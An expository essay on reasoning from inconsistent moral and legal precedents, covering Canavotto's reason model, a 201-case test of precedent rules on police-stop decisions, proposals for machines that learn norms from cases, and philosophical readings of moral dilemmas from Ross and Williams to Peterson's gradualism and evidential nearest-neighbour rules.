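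The same reasoning settles Nora's case once F is in the case base. F ranks a sprained wrist above a deathbed promise, so an injury that needs a hospital must also outrank the promise. B gives the opposite ranking, but only for an injury that needed no hospital. Only a decision to keep the promise would add a new contradiction, so driving is obligatory. Oddly, adding a precedent that contradicts B settles an open question. That is reasonable if F deserves as much trust as B, but this is only an assumption of the model.

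More generally, a precedent can oppose or support a decision made for a given reason. A precedent for the other side opposes the decision if the precedent's own reason is present in the new case and the reason for the new decision was present in the precedent but lost. A precedent for the same side supports the decision if the precedent's reason is part of the reason for the new decision and won against at least all the factors favouring the other side in the new case. Canavotto proves that the rule excludes a decision exactly when at least one precedent opposes it and none supports it.

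This also makes the rule practical. A direct search for new contradictions would have to compare 2²⁰ pairs of reasons, or about a million, with ten factors on each side. Canavotto's test needs at most 150 comparisons for 50 precedents on each side.

### Why two duties never clash

Canavotto also proves that exactly one of three things holds for any new case, however inconsistent the case base is:

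- The judge must decide for one side.
- The judge must decide for the other side.
- The judge may decide for either side.

The main step is to show that the judge can always make at least one decision that adds no contradiction. Suppose a decision for helping would add one, even if the judge cited every factor in its favour. Then some precedent must have ranked the commitment above all those factors, for a reason that is also present now. A decision for the commitment that cites everything on that side would only repeat rankings this precedent already contains, so it can't add a contradiction.

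This logic therefore never produces two clashing duties. If two judges had ruled in opposite ways on cases exactly like Nora's, each citing everything that favoured their own ruling, she would be permitted to decide either way. A philosopher who believes in genuine moral dilemmas might say instead that she ought to do both and will fail in one duty, but the model cannot express that view.

When a judge is free to decide either way, the precedents allow the judge to call the drive either obligatory or forbidden. This is also different from a verdict of "permissible", because the precedents give no support for calling the drive optional.

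When both decisions are open but each contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring the one that contradicts fewer, provided that at least as many precedents support it as support the other. In one of her examples, every possible decision for the plaintiff contradicts one precedent, and the only possible decision for the defendant contradicts two and has no more support, so the plaintiff should win. Morello and Ciabattoni show that, in the result model, choosing the decision with the fewest conflicts amounts to giving each binding precedent one vote, so precedents are counted again, but only those that pass the strict test.

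### A test on 201 court decisions

*The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, 2025) tests several such rules on 201 decisions by United States courts. Each court had to decide whether the police had enough reason to suspect a drug offence to keep a stopped driver waiting. The paper describes the cases with 18 factors, such as nervous behaviour, all of which count towards suspicion. A decision that found suspicion therefore binds any case with the same factors or more, and a decision that found no suspicion binds any case with the same factors or fewer.

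The simplest rule follows the binding precedents if they all agree and otherwise abstains. A second rule follows the majority, and a third uses log-odds to give reliable precedents more weight. For comparison, the researchers trained a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They split the cases at random 30 times, each time using 80% for learning and the rest for testing.

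Each score is the average of two F1 scores, one for each outcome. F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. A program that found suspicion every time would score about 0.38.

| Rule | Share of cases decided | F1 on decided cases | F1 if abstentions count as "suspicion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain on any conflict | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Majority | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
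| Log-odds | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

Abstaining on every conflict gives the best score on the cases it decides because it leaves out most of the difficult ones. It scores worst when a default answer replaces each abstention. With only about 40 test cases in each split, the other differences are too small to show which method is best. But the precedent rules did about as well as the random forest, and unlike the forest, they can list the past decisions behind each answer.

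### Weighing precedents by their record

The log-odds rule estimates how reliable each precedent is by finding the other training cases that the precedent should bind and counting how often the courts decided them the same way. If the two outcomes are equally common overall, a precedent that courts followed nine times out of ten has odds of 9 to 1, and one followed six times out of ten has odds of 1.5 to 1. The rule then multiplies the odds of the precedents on each side, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

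Two precedents at 60% thus have combined odds of 2.25, and a single opposing precedent at 90% beats them easily with 9. It would take six at 60% to outweigh it. A precedent that courts followed only half the time has odds of 1 and changes nothing, although in a majority vote it would count as much as any other. (If one outcome is more common, the formula includes a correction so that its frequency doesn't count again with every precedent. It also allows for greater uncertainty about precedents with a short record.)

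Multiplying odds is correct only if the precedents are independent pieces of evidence, and often they aren't. If one decision found suspicion from two factors and another found it from the same two plus a third, then the first binds every case that the second binds. The program therefore prunes the first and keeps the second, which is closer to the new case. After pruning, it cited an average of 2.47 precedents per decision, compared with 6.14 for a similar rule without pruning.

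In a case that Morello and colleagues label c1, the driver seemed nervous, refused consent to a search and gave suspicious answers. The data set records a fourth factor only as "other". The court found no suspicion. In two earlier cases, courts had found suspicion, once from the first three factors and once from nervousness and suspicious answers alone. In a single earlier case, which had the same four factors as c1, the court had found no suspicion.

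The majority rule followed the two weaker precedents and got the case wrong. The log-odds rule got it right because the single opposing precedent had the better record. But pruning had already removed one of the two weaker precedents, so the log-odds rule weighed only one precedent on each side.

The log-odds rule also gives a degree of confidence with each answer. When the researchers had it abstain where its confidence was lowest, its scores on the remaining cases generally rose. It abstained on many cases where all the precedents agreed and answered several with confidence where they conflicted, so disagreement among precedents is an imperfect guide to how doubtful a case is.

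The weak point of this method for moral cases is that it treats a precedent as reliable if other judges decided similar cases the same way. The program would therefore discount the first ruling against a widespread injustice just when it was most needed.

### Court rank and date

Courts have another way to deal with conflicting precedents. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example with two precedents about trade secrets. In both, the plaintiff had taken security measures, but anyone could work out the secret by taking the product apart. In the first, the plaintiff had also told outsiders the secret, and still won. In the second, the defendant had used deception, and still won. Under the result model, both precedents bind a new case with all four factors, and they require opposite decisions.

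A common-law judge would ask which courts made these decisions, and when. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Keep only precedents from courts whose decisions bind the present court.
2. Drop decisions that a court has since overruled, and those that the present court itself made in ignorance of a binding precedent.
3. Among the rest, follow the highest court.
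4. If that court has decided both ways, follow its latest decision.

The procedure always gives a single answer if at least one precedent remains and no two decisions have the same date. It can fail when the highest court reaches opposite decisions so close together, for example in the same week, that neither set of judges could have read the other's reasons. Di Florio and colleagues call this a "genuine conflict", meaning only that rank and date don't settle it.

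Ethics has no obvious equivalent of a court's rank. A high court's decision settles the law for the courts below it, but a moral verdict doesn't become correct because someone important gave it. Date is a little more promising. Di Florio and colleagues explain the preference for recent decisions by political, economic and social change, and a later moral verdict may likewise reflect experience that earlier judges lacked. But it may also reflect a new prejudice, so its date alone is a weak reason to prefer it.

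The procedure is better suited to organisations with their own chain of authority. A hospital could let its central ethics committee's rulings override those of departmental committees, and recent rulings override older ones. Staff could then work out what the hospital's policy is, but not whether it is right.

### Proposals for machines

Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire norms through the reason model. The usual alternatives are to write all the rules by hand, which requires foreseeing every complication, or to train a model on examples, which leaves it unclear what the model has learned. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) describes norms that grow piecemeal out of many people's decisions about particular situations, as the common law does.

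One possible application is a robot childminder. Canavotto also presented this application at a seminar that Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues report on in *Normative Reasoning for AI*. If a parent let a child stay up on a school night because a grandparent was visiting, the robot would then rank the visit above the school night. If the other parent had once decided the opposite, the robot would need something like Canavotto's repair to make any further decisions.

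Morello and Ciabattoni imagine a robot whose precedents come from users' answers to questionnaires, each about a specific situation. They expect contradictions because users disagree, some cases are close enough that one person might answer either way, and the factors may leave out something important. Their own remedy is to learn how reliable each precedent is. The robot could then explain an action by naming the answers it relied on, but so far they have tested the method only on the police stops.

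Ciabattoni, Horty and the computer scientist Cristinel Mateis have €594,956 for a larger project that runs from December 2024 to November 2028, according to *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, a page from the Viennese research fund WWTF. They plan to translate written codes of norms into logical form automatically and to have machines learn further norms from simple decisions.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) combines ranked reasons with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The program would use its ranking to work out which actions are permissible in its current situation, and a filter would block the rest. The program is also meant to learn the ranking step by step.

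Rankings, unlike numerical weights, don't always determine how one reason compares with several others combined. Suppose one precedent ranks a promise above a sprained ankle, and another ranks it above a missed train. Neither settles whether the promise outweighs the ankle and the train together, so the reason model leaves this open until somebody judges such a case. A program with numerical weights can add up the weights and answer at once.

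Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, take the numerical approach. Their program searches for weights that reproduce the verdicts on a set of judged cases, and it also learns how much some considerations strengthen or weaken others. They tested it on artificial cases drawn from sets of 5 to 100 considerations, learning from 200 cases and predicting the verdicts on 300 more. With 100 considerations, it was right well over 80% of the time. With 50, it was right more than 90% of the time, even when up to 40% of the verdicts it learned from were replaced with random ones. Giving every consideration the same weight was right 62% to 73% of the time.

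So the program copes well with contradictory precedents, at least when most of the verdicts are sound. But the researchers had generated the correct verdicts from hidden weights, so there was always a set of weights to find. Real moral verdicts may not fit any set of weights. Even then, the program would answer the question about the promise, the ankle and the train, whereas the reason model would leave it to a person.

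## What a clash between two good precedents can mean

Suppose people judged both of Nora's closest precedents correctly. In A, someone broke a lunch date to help a bleeding cyclist, and in B, someone left a dying parent to help a neighbour with a sprained ankle. The two cases support opposite verdicts on Nora's drive, but neither shows how a serious injury compares with a serious promise.

There are five ways to understand Nora's position:

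| Reading | Driving the stranger to hospital | Going to the friend |
|---|---|---|
| One duty overrides the other | Obligatory or forbidden | The reverse |
| Either act will do | Permissible | Permissible |
| Genuine dilemma | Wrong | Wrong |
| Degrees of rightness | Somewhat right and somewhat wrong | Somewhat right and somewhat wrong |
| No fact of the matter | Neither definitely right nor definitely wrong | Neither definitely right nor definitely wrong |

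### One duty overrides the other

The philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished prima facie duties from duties all things considered. As Nair explains in *Moral Dilemmas*, people have a prima facie duty to do something if there is something to be said for doing it. What they ought to do all things considered depends on everything that bears on the choice. Nora has a prima facie duty to the stranger and another to her friend, but that leaves open which one she ought to act on.

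Often the answer is obvious. In an example from Plato, somebody borrows a weapon from a friend, who later asks for it back when he is no longer in his right mind. The duty to protect people from harm overrides the duty to return the weapon, which can wait until the friend recovers. But no fixed ranking of duties would settle every such case because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out, the promise may be very important and the harm mild. In Nora's precedents, for example, helping wins in A and the promise wins in B.

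One duty may override the other even if Nora can't tell which. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, compares such cases to history and physics, where some evidence may support one hypothesis and some a rival. Historians who can't decide between two accounts of a battle don't conclude that neither is correct.

The best-known hard case comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in occupied France wanted to join the Free French forces, partly to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But he was his mother's only consolation. Some philosophers think the difficulty was uncertainty about the consequences. On this view, he ought to have gone if he knew he would make a real difference to the war, and stayed if he knew he would make almost none. Others think the two duties would have been equally weighty even if he had known exactly what would happen.

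McConnell's main argument for a hidden right answer starts from how people behave in these situations. They ask for advice beforehand, as Sartre's student did, and worry afterwards that they did the wrong thing, and both reactions seem sensible. But if the student ought to do both things, a well-informed adviser could only tell him to do both, and afterwards he would know that he had failed in one duty. Asking and doubting make more sense if only one choice is right and he doesn't know which.

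People who believe in genuine dilemmas can reply that the student has reason to ask because he can't be sure that he is in one. McConnell thinks this reply creates problems. If it always makes sense to keep looking for the right answer, then people should act as if dilemmas never occurred, and no particular case can serve as an example of one. If it eventually becomes irrational to keep looking, then the student's lasting doubts are irrational, which seems harsh.

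This reply is hasty, because the student's request for advice shows only that he thinks there may be an answer. A doctor can likewise keep looking for a treatment without believing that every disease has one. The student could also have good evidence that his conflict is genuine without being certain of it.

Symmetrical cases are much harder to explain this way. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, he will have both killed. The student's two duties are of different kinds, so one might turn out to be stronger, but Sophie has the same duty to each child, and neither can override the other. More information about the consequences wouldn't help her either.

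### Either act will do

Those who deny that genuine dilemmas exist usually say that Sophie's duty is disjunctive, meaning that she ought to save one child or the other. In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) holds that this kind of duty is the only one anyone has in an insoluble conflict. On this reading, Nora ought to drive the stranger or go to her friend. She may do either, but it would be wrong to do neither and go home. Canavotto's logic of precedent fits this reading best, since it leaves the judge free to decide for either side.

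The disjunctive answer is natural in many everyday cases. If a swimmer can reach only one of two drowning people, few of us would say that she does wrong whichever one she saves. Similarly, someone who can afford to give to only one good charity does not wrong the others.

The disjunctive answer is less convincing when every option seems forbidden. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, separates obligation dilemmas, in which more than one act is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which no available act is permissible. He thinks the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. The student's choice, if it is a dilemma at all, is an obligation dilemma, because he seems to have two positive duties. Sophie's choice looks more like a prohibition dilemma. "She may save either child" sounds acceptable, but "she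 may send either child to be killed" does not, although both sentences describe the same choice. Nora's conflict is between two positive duties, so the disjunctive answer suits her case better than Sophie's.

### Neither better nor equal

Even if neither of Nora's duties is stronger, they are probably not equally strong. Exact equality would be a remarkable coincidence, and it would mean that any small addition to one side would settle the matter. Suppose the stranger has a sprained wrist as well as a broken leg. Someone who couldn't decide before would probably still be unable to decide, which suggests that the two sides were never exactly equal.

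The philosopher Ruth Chang calls options related in this way *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Other philosophers think that some options can't be compared at all. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, Thomas Nagel argued that moral reasons come from several sources of value that are not always comparable, so some conflicts between them may have no solution.

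Parity explains how Nora could know everything relevant and still find neither act better. Whether both acts are permissible depends on the standard for right action, and Peterson describes two in *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023). If an act is right whenever no alternative is better, then two acts on a par are both right. If an act is wrong unless it is at least as good as every alternative, then both are wrong.

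### Both acts are wrong

In a *genuine moral dilemma*, an agent ought to do each of two acts and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Kant, Mill and Ross assumed that a good moral theory would rule out such situations, and philosophers did not seriously challenge that assumption until about the 1960s.

The definition is narrower than the everyday use of "dilemma". Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) excludes choices that are merely wrenching, cases where someone does the right thing but still owes an apology, and choices among equally needy people if none of them has a particular claim on the agent's help. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's encyclopedia article *Moral Dilemmas* (2005) similarly distinguishes moral reasons from moral requirements. A reason is a requirement if it would be wrong not to act on it without an adequate justification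 or excuse. Someone who can keep only one of two promises therefore faces conflicting requirements, but someone who can help only one of two needy strangers may not.

One way to test whether something is a requirement is to imagine that nothing conflicts with it. If Nora had no other engagement, it would be wrong for her to leave a man with a broken leg on an empty road. If she had met nobody on the way, it would be wrong for her to break her promise to a dying friend. She therefore seems to have two real requirements, and the open question is whether one overrides the other.

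The case for genuine dilemmas is strongest for duties that protect people from losses nobody should have to bear. The philosopher Lisa Tessman calls these requirements non-negotiable, because no benefit to anyone else makes up for violating them. If two of them conflict, the agent fails morally whatever she does. Alan Donagan, who argued against genuine dilemmas, also thought moral rules hold absolutely, but he believed each rule contains unstated conditions that account for the apparent exceptions, so the duty to keep a deathbed promise might not apply when somebody else is in urgent need. Donagan accepted that people can trap themselves by doing wrong, for instance by making two promises they know conflict, but Nora has done no such wrong.

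Part of the disagreement is about what "wrong" means. Sinnott-Armstrong notes that it can mean violating a requirement that nothing overrides, or violating one that overrides everything against it. Dilemmas are impossible in the second sense, because two conflicting duties can't each override the other. A believer in dilemmas has to use the first sense, in which both of Nora's options may be wrong.

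Genuine dilemmas are also a problem for a case base that gives each act exactly one verdict. If Nora is in a genuine dilemma, the drive is both obligatory, because not making it is wrong, and forbidden, because making it is wrong.

### How a dilemma leads to a contradiction

The best-known argument against dilemmas derives a contradiction from five premises. In the symbols, O means "ought to", C means "can", A is driving the stranger and B is going to the friend. (These letters stand for Nora's two options here, not for her precedents.)

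1. Nora ought to drive the stranger: OA.
2. Nora ought to go to her friend: OB.
3. Nora cannot do both: not C(A and B).
4. Oughts combine, so if she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both: if OA and OB, then O(A and B).
5. "Ought" implies "can": if O(A and B), then C(A and B).

Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that Nora ought to do both. Premise 5 then implies that she can do both, which contradicts premise 3. Since premise 3 is a fact about her evening, at least one of the others must be false.

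Opponents of dilemmas, including McConnell, Donagan and Earl Conee, say that premises 1 and 2 can't both be true in such a case. Conee tried to prove this by considering the morally best lives a person could lead from now on. If morality requires an act, he argued, the person does that act in all of these lives. But nobody can do two incompatible acts in the same life, so morality can't require both.

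Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, replies that the argument assumes a comparative standard, under which the best available option is always good enough. Morality might instead have a fixed standard that sometimes no option meets. Suppose a club absolutely forbids its members to break promises. A member who has made two conflicting promises will break the rule even if she chooses the better option. Conee accepted that a club could have such rules but denied that morality could be like that. Vallentyne concludes that no morally neutral argument can settle the question, and that Conee's argument won't persuade anyone who believes in dilemmas. This seems right, because "the best you can do is always permissible" is itself a moral claim.

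Bernard Williams rejected premise 4, the agglomeration principle, in his essay *Ethical Consistency* (1965). He says that a person who understands such a conflict does not believe that he ought to do both things: "What he thinks is that he ought to do each of them" (quoted in Beirlaen, *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, 2011). Likewise, the person can do each of them but not both.

Dropping agglomeration altogether would block some obvious conclusions. In an example from Horty, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, because the law requires it. As a pacifist, he also ought not to fight. He obviously ought to perform the alternative service, but we reach that conclusion by combining the two duties. Beirlaen therefore suggests that duties combine only when the agent can fulfil them together. Smith can obey the law without fighting, so his duties combine,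 but Nora's don't.

Other defenders of dilemmas, such as E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, rejected premise 5. Some reasons to doubt it have nothing to do with dilemmas. For example, a man who has promised to drive a friend to the airport doesn't escape the duty by getting too drunk to drive. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation. We seldom tell people they ought to do something unless we think they can, but it may still be true that they ought to when they can't.

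Rejecting premise 5 isn't enough if the other usual principles of the logic of duty remain. One of them is that if something ought to happen, whatever logically follows from it ought to happen too. Anything follows from a contradiction, so, as Nair shows, if Nora ought to do two logically incompatible things together, she also ought to do everything else, including stealing the stranger's wallet.

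Another argument against dilemmas rests on two assumptions. One is that the same act can't be both obligatory and forbidden. The other is that if doing one thing makes another unavoidable, a duty to do the one brings a duty to do the other. The argument doesn't require agglomeration or "ought implies can". If Nora drives the stranger, she can't be at her friend's bedside, so her duty to drive brings a duty to stay away. But she also has a duty to go, which makes going both obligatory and forbidden.

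The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the more powerful argument because its principles are harder to deny. Most defenders of dilemmas who respond to it reject the principle that duties spread to their unavoidable consequences. They can cite the Good Samaritan paradox. Nora can help an injured stranger only if there is an injured stranger, but it doesn't follow that there ought to be one. This is an independent reason to restrict the principle, but it doesn't show that the principle fails in Nora's case.

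### Marcus on consistent rules

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that moral rules can be consistent even when they produce a dilemma. She called a set of rules consistent if "there is some possible world in which they are all obeyable" in every circumstance that arises there. The rules "visit the dying when you have promised to" and "take badly injured people to hospital" are consistent in this sense, because there could be a world where nobody on the way to a promised visit ever has to help an injured person. Nora's conflict therefore comes from what happened on the road rather than from any inconsistency in the rules.

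Rules are inconsistent if nobody could ever obey them all. Williams's example is a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting. Williams doubted there was much of interest to say about such a man.

Marcus also used a symmetrical example, a doctor who can't save both of two patients in equal need. Greenspan (1983) agrees with her that the doctor's problem is more than uncertainty about which patient to save. The same rule requires the doctor to save each of them, and that rule is consistent by Marcus's definition.

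Under her definition, A and B can both stay in the case base as they are, because a new case that brings their duties into conflict doesn't prove that either verdict was mistaken. Precedent F, the sprained wrist, is different because it reverses the ranking in B.

Consistency in this sense doesn't help the person who has to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep a client's secrets but must also tell the court if the client lies under oath. She could obey both rules if clients never lied, but that doesn't help her when her client does. A theory that allows dilemmas may be consistent and still fail to guide action, because it requires incompatible acts.

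### Whether regret shows that Nora broke a duty

Suppose Nora drives the stranger to hospital, and her friend dies alone. She will feel terrible, but she would also have felt terrible if she had gone to her friend and left the stranger. Williams thought such feelings were important evidence about moral conflict. He pointed out that when we discover that two beliefs conflict, we have to give up at least one, and we don't usually miss it. But a desire that we decide not to act on may persist as regret, and he thought a duty could persist in the same way. Philosophers call what remains *moral residue*.

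The argument from moral residue to dilemmas runs as follows:

1. Whichever act the agent chooses, she will feel remorse or guilt afterwards.
2. That feeling will be appropriate in either case.
3. Remorse and guilt are appropriate only if the person has done something wrong.
4. So the agent does something wrong whichever act she chooses.

McConnell objects that the argument is circular. Everyone agrees that Nora should feel bad, but she might appropriately feel regret, which doesn't imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain but hasn't done wrong. We can even regret things we had no part in, such as a fire at a neighbour's house. In McConnell's view, remorse differs from regret in that it involves believing one has done wrong. So anyone who insists that Nora should feel remorse is already assuming that she did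 wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Nair points out a gap in this objection. If guilt also differs from regret in some other way, perhaps in how it feels or what it moves people to do, we could identify Nora's feeling as guilt without first deciding whether she did wrong, and the argument would not be circular.

But it would still need the claim that guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing, and there are plausible counterexamples. In one of McConnell's later examples, a careful driver called Bill kills a seven-year-old boy who sleds under his car. Bill couldn't have seen the boy and wasn't at fault, yet he feels something very like guilt. Most of us would be disturbed if he calmly said he had nothing to feel guilty about. His feeling makes sense as a human reaction, but it isn't evidence that he broke a duty.

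Precedent A also shows that moral residue can remain even when one duty clearly overrides the other, so residue alone does not prove that a dilemma is genuine. The helper was right to take the cyclist to hospital but still owed an explanation, and probably an apology, to the person left waiting at lunch. Ross said much the same about breaking a minor promise to help someone in need.

Residue does help to show that a duty can remain after it has been overridden. Sinnott-Armstrong compares duties to physical forces. A weaker force doesn't disappear when a stronger one pushes the other way, and an overridden duty can still justify an apology or compensation. Fives (2024) objects that even this needs further argument, because Williams has to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed. A natural explanation is that someone suffered a real loss. Nora's friend had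 a claim on her company, and an emergency elsewhere doesn't make that claim worthless. But this explanation works whether or not Nora did anything wrong.

### Both acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong

On all the readings so far, an act is either right or wrong. Peterson calls this view the binary theory and rejects it. According to his gradualist hypothesis, some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. He had already applied this idea to cases on the border between two moral principles, and Nora's case is a natural candidate for the same treatment.

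Several more familiar ideas sound similar:

- Seriousness. Murder is more seriously wrong than speeding, but both can be entirely wrong. An act that is somewhat wrong is also somewhat right.
- Goodness. Everyone agrees that things can be partly good and partly bad. Peterson gives the example of Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, which has great music and a weak libretto. Gradualism makes the more controversial claim that right and wrong themselves have degrees.
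- Vagueness. A concept is vague if there is no sharp boundary between the cases it fits and the cases it doesn't, as with "bald". Degrees of rightness could have sharp boundaries, for instance if there were just one category between right and wrong.

Part of the evidence is linguistic. In Peterson's surveys, large majorities judged some acts to be both right and wrong to some degree. This suggests that people find such verdicts meaningful, though they may have meant only that there were reasons for and against those acts.

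The main philosophical argument starts from conflicting reasons. Some reasons lose their force in certain circumstances, but others affect an act's moral standing whatever else is true. Sartre's student has reasons of the second kind both for joining the Free French and for staying with his mother. An accurate verdict on an act should reflect every reason that affects its moral standing. Calling either act simply "right" would leave out the reasons against it, so the accurate verdict is that each is somewhat right and somewhat wrong.

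Peterson also defends a form of consequentialism in which rightness depends on several things at once, such as total well-being and equality. In the example below, he suggests that B might be right to degree 0.99, while A and C are each right to about degree 0.5.

| Act | Alice's well-being | Bob's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 49 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

B's high score is attractive, since B is almost the best act in both respects. C's score is harder to accept. C leaves Alice and Bob with nothing, and it counts as half right only because their shares are equal. Many people would say that C is simply wrong, despite having one good feature.

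This is also the natural reply to the argument from conflicting reasons. Someone who accepts the binary theory can fully describe Nora's drive by saying that it is right and that there was a weighty reason against it. Peterson answers that adding the reason would make no difference to what people do once they know that the act is right, but it can. Suppose someone could save a child either by using another person as a means or without doing so. A believer in binary verdicts would choose the rescue that uses nobody, because there is a reason against the other. In Nora's case, the reason against the drive could lead her to phone her friend from the car.

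Gradualists need a separate rule for choosing, because knowing that an act is somewhat right doesn't settle whether Nora should do it. Peterson (2023) asks whether to choose the act that is right to the highest degree or to choose at random among all the acts that are somewhat right. He favours choosing at random, with probabilities that match the degrees. If the drive were right to degree 0.6 and the visit to degree 0.4, Nora should give the drive a 60% chance.

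This is hard to defend. If the drive is more right than the visit, it is unclear why she should ever choose the visit. Suppose two bets on a die roll each pay $1. One wins on 1 to 4, the other on 5 or 6. Someone who always takes the better bet wins two thirds of the time. Someone who takes it two thirds of the time, to match its chance of winning, and takes the other bet the rest of the time wins only five ninths of the time. The rule is alarming when an act is almost entirely right. If some minor reason made it right only to degree 0.99 to save a drowning child, someone who followed the rule would let the child drown one time in a hundred.

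Peterson's defence uses choices that lead to further choices. Suppose someone can save a child by using one person as a means, which is right to degree 0.99, or by using two people, which is right to degree 0.98 but also makes it possible to save more children later. Someone who always chose the most right act would never get to save the others. But this shows only that the degrees were wrong, because making further rescues possible should already count in an act's favour. Gradualists can avoid these problems by always choosing the most right act, but then the exact degrees no longer matter, and a ranking of the acts would be enough.

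### There is no fact of the matter

Imagine a series of strangers on Nora's road, each hurt slightly worse than the last, from a sprained ankle to a severed artery. She ought to go to her friend at the start of the series, as in B, and to drive at the end. It is hard to believe that there is an exact degree of injury at which her duty changes. If there isn't, it is indeterminate for some injuries in between whether she ought to drive, and the broken leg may be one of them.

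In *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Peterson discusses a similar example from Tom Dougherty about noisy parties. Making noise is definitely not wrong at 8 p.m. and definitely wrong at 3 a.m., but at midnight it is indeterminate whether it is wrong. Miriam Schoenfield builds a series of abortions in which each fetus is a day, a minute or even a second older than the last.

Philosophers disagree about where such indeterminacy comes from. On the epistemic account, there is a sharp boundary that we can't locate. One of Nora's duties would then override the other, but she couldn't find out which. On the semantic account, our use of the word "wrong" isn't precise enough to settle every case. Schoenfield defends an ontic account, on which the indeterminacy is in morality itself and would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language.

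Indeterminacy differs from both parity and gradualism. If Nora's options are on a par, it is definitely true that neither is better. If gradualism is correct, it may be definitely true that the drive is somewhat right and somewhat wrong. If the case is indeterminate, it is neither definitely true that the drive is wrong nor definitely true that it isn't.

The main objection is that indeterminacy leaves people without an answer when they have to decide what to do, which Dougherty himself accepts. He suggests that a new social convention can sometimes help. If all the residents of a building come to accept parties until midnight, and everyone knows this, such parties become acceptable. People might also come to accept that an emergency on the road excuses a missed visit, even to a dying friend. But Peterson doubts that a convention could resolve deeper disagreements, such as the one over abortion.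 A new convention would also come too late for Nora, who has to decide tonight.

In practice, she might treat an indeterminate case as one where either act will do, but what she could truthfully say afterwards would differ. If both acts were permissible, she could tell her friend's family that she did nothing wrong. If there was no fact of the matter, she couldn't truthfully say that, nor could they truthfully say that she had done wrong.

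## How to tell a real conflict from error, ignorance or disagreement

Nora has to choose among these readings only if her precedents really clash. Somebody may have misjudged A or B. The descriptions may leave out a detail that would settle the matter, or the case base may lack the cases she needs. People may hold different moral standards, so the judge in A would have decided B the other way. Any of these could produce the same close vote as a genuine dilemma.

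### Margin and support

If only Nora's two closest precedents vote, "obligatory" gets 0.80 from A and "forbidden" gets 0.78 from B. The margin is 0.02/1.58, or 0.013.

Now suppose Omar consults a case base about a different problem. A friend who recently died had secret debts, and Omar wonders whether to tell the family. His two closest precedents concern a lost wallet, which the finder had to return, and a diary, which the finder was forbidden to read. Their similarities to his case are only 0.10 and 0.09, so his margin is 0.01/0.19, or 0.053.

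Nora has plenty of evidence that points both ways and Omar has almost no evidence, yet his margin is four times as wide as hers. Only the support, about 0.8 for her and 0.1 for him, shows this difference in evidence.

### Similarity as evidence

The computer scientist Thierry Denoeux designed a nearest-neighbour rule that measures the two kinds of doubt separately. Denoeux (1995), in *A k-Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory*, objected that even a distance-weighted vote can give considerable importance to very dissimilar cases. His alternative treats each neighbour as a piece of evidence that may be weak. Denoeux, Kanjanatarakul and Sriboonchitta (2019), in *A New Evidential K-Nearest Neighbor Rule based on Contextual Discounting*, restate it in roughly these steps:

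1. Give each precedent's verdict a mass, or share of belief, of β = αe^(−γd²), where d is the distance to the new case. The constant α, at most 1, caps the weight of even a perfect match, and γ sets how quickly the mass falls with distance.
2. Leave the remaining 1 − β uncommitted, so that it favours no verdict.
3. Combine the precedents by multiplying their masses, a procedure called Dempster's rule.

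For Nora and Omar, we can simply use each similarity score as β. The 0.80 then means that Nora believes to degree 0.80 that A is a reliable guide to her case. If A is not a reliable guide, it tells her nothing. With two precedents, there are four possibilities:

| Which precedents are reliable guides | Where the mass goes | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Conflict | 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624 | 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.009 |
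| Only the closer one | Obligatory | 0.80 × 0.22 = 0.176 | 0.10 × 0.91 = 0.091 |
| Only the other one | Forbidden | 0.20 × 0.78 = 0.156 | 0.90 × 0.09 = 0.081 |
| Neither | Uncommitted | 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044 | 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.819 |

Nora's trouble is conflict and Omar's is ignorance.

Dempster's rule then discards the conflict and scales up the rest to add to 1. Nora ends up with 0.468 for "obligatory", 0.415 for "forbidden" and 0.117 uncommitted, which looks like an ordinary close vote. The rule discards the conflict because it assumes that an act can have only one verdict, so two precedents with different verdicts can't both be reliable guides. But a believer in genuine dilemmas would say that both precedents are right about Nora's case and that she will do wrong either way. Anyone who wants to leave that possibility open should record the conflict before rescaling.

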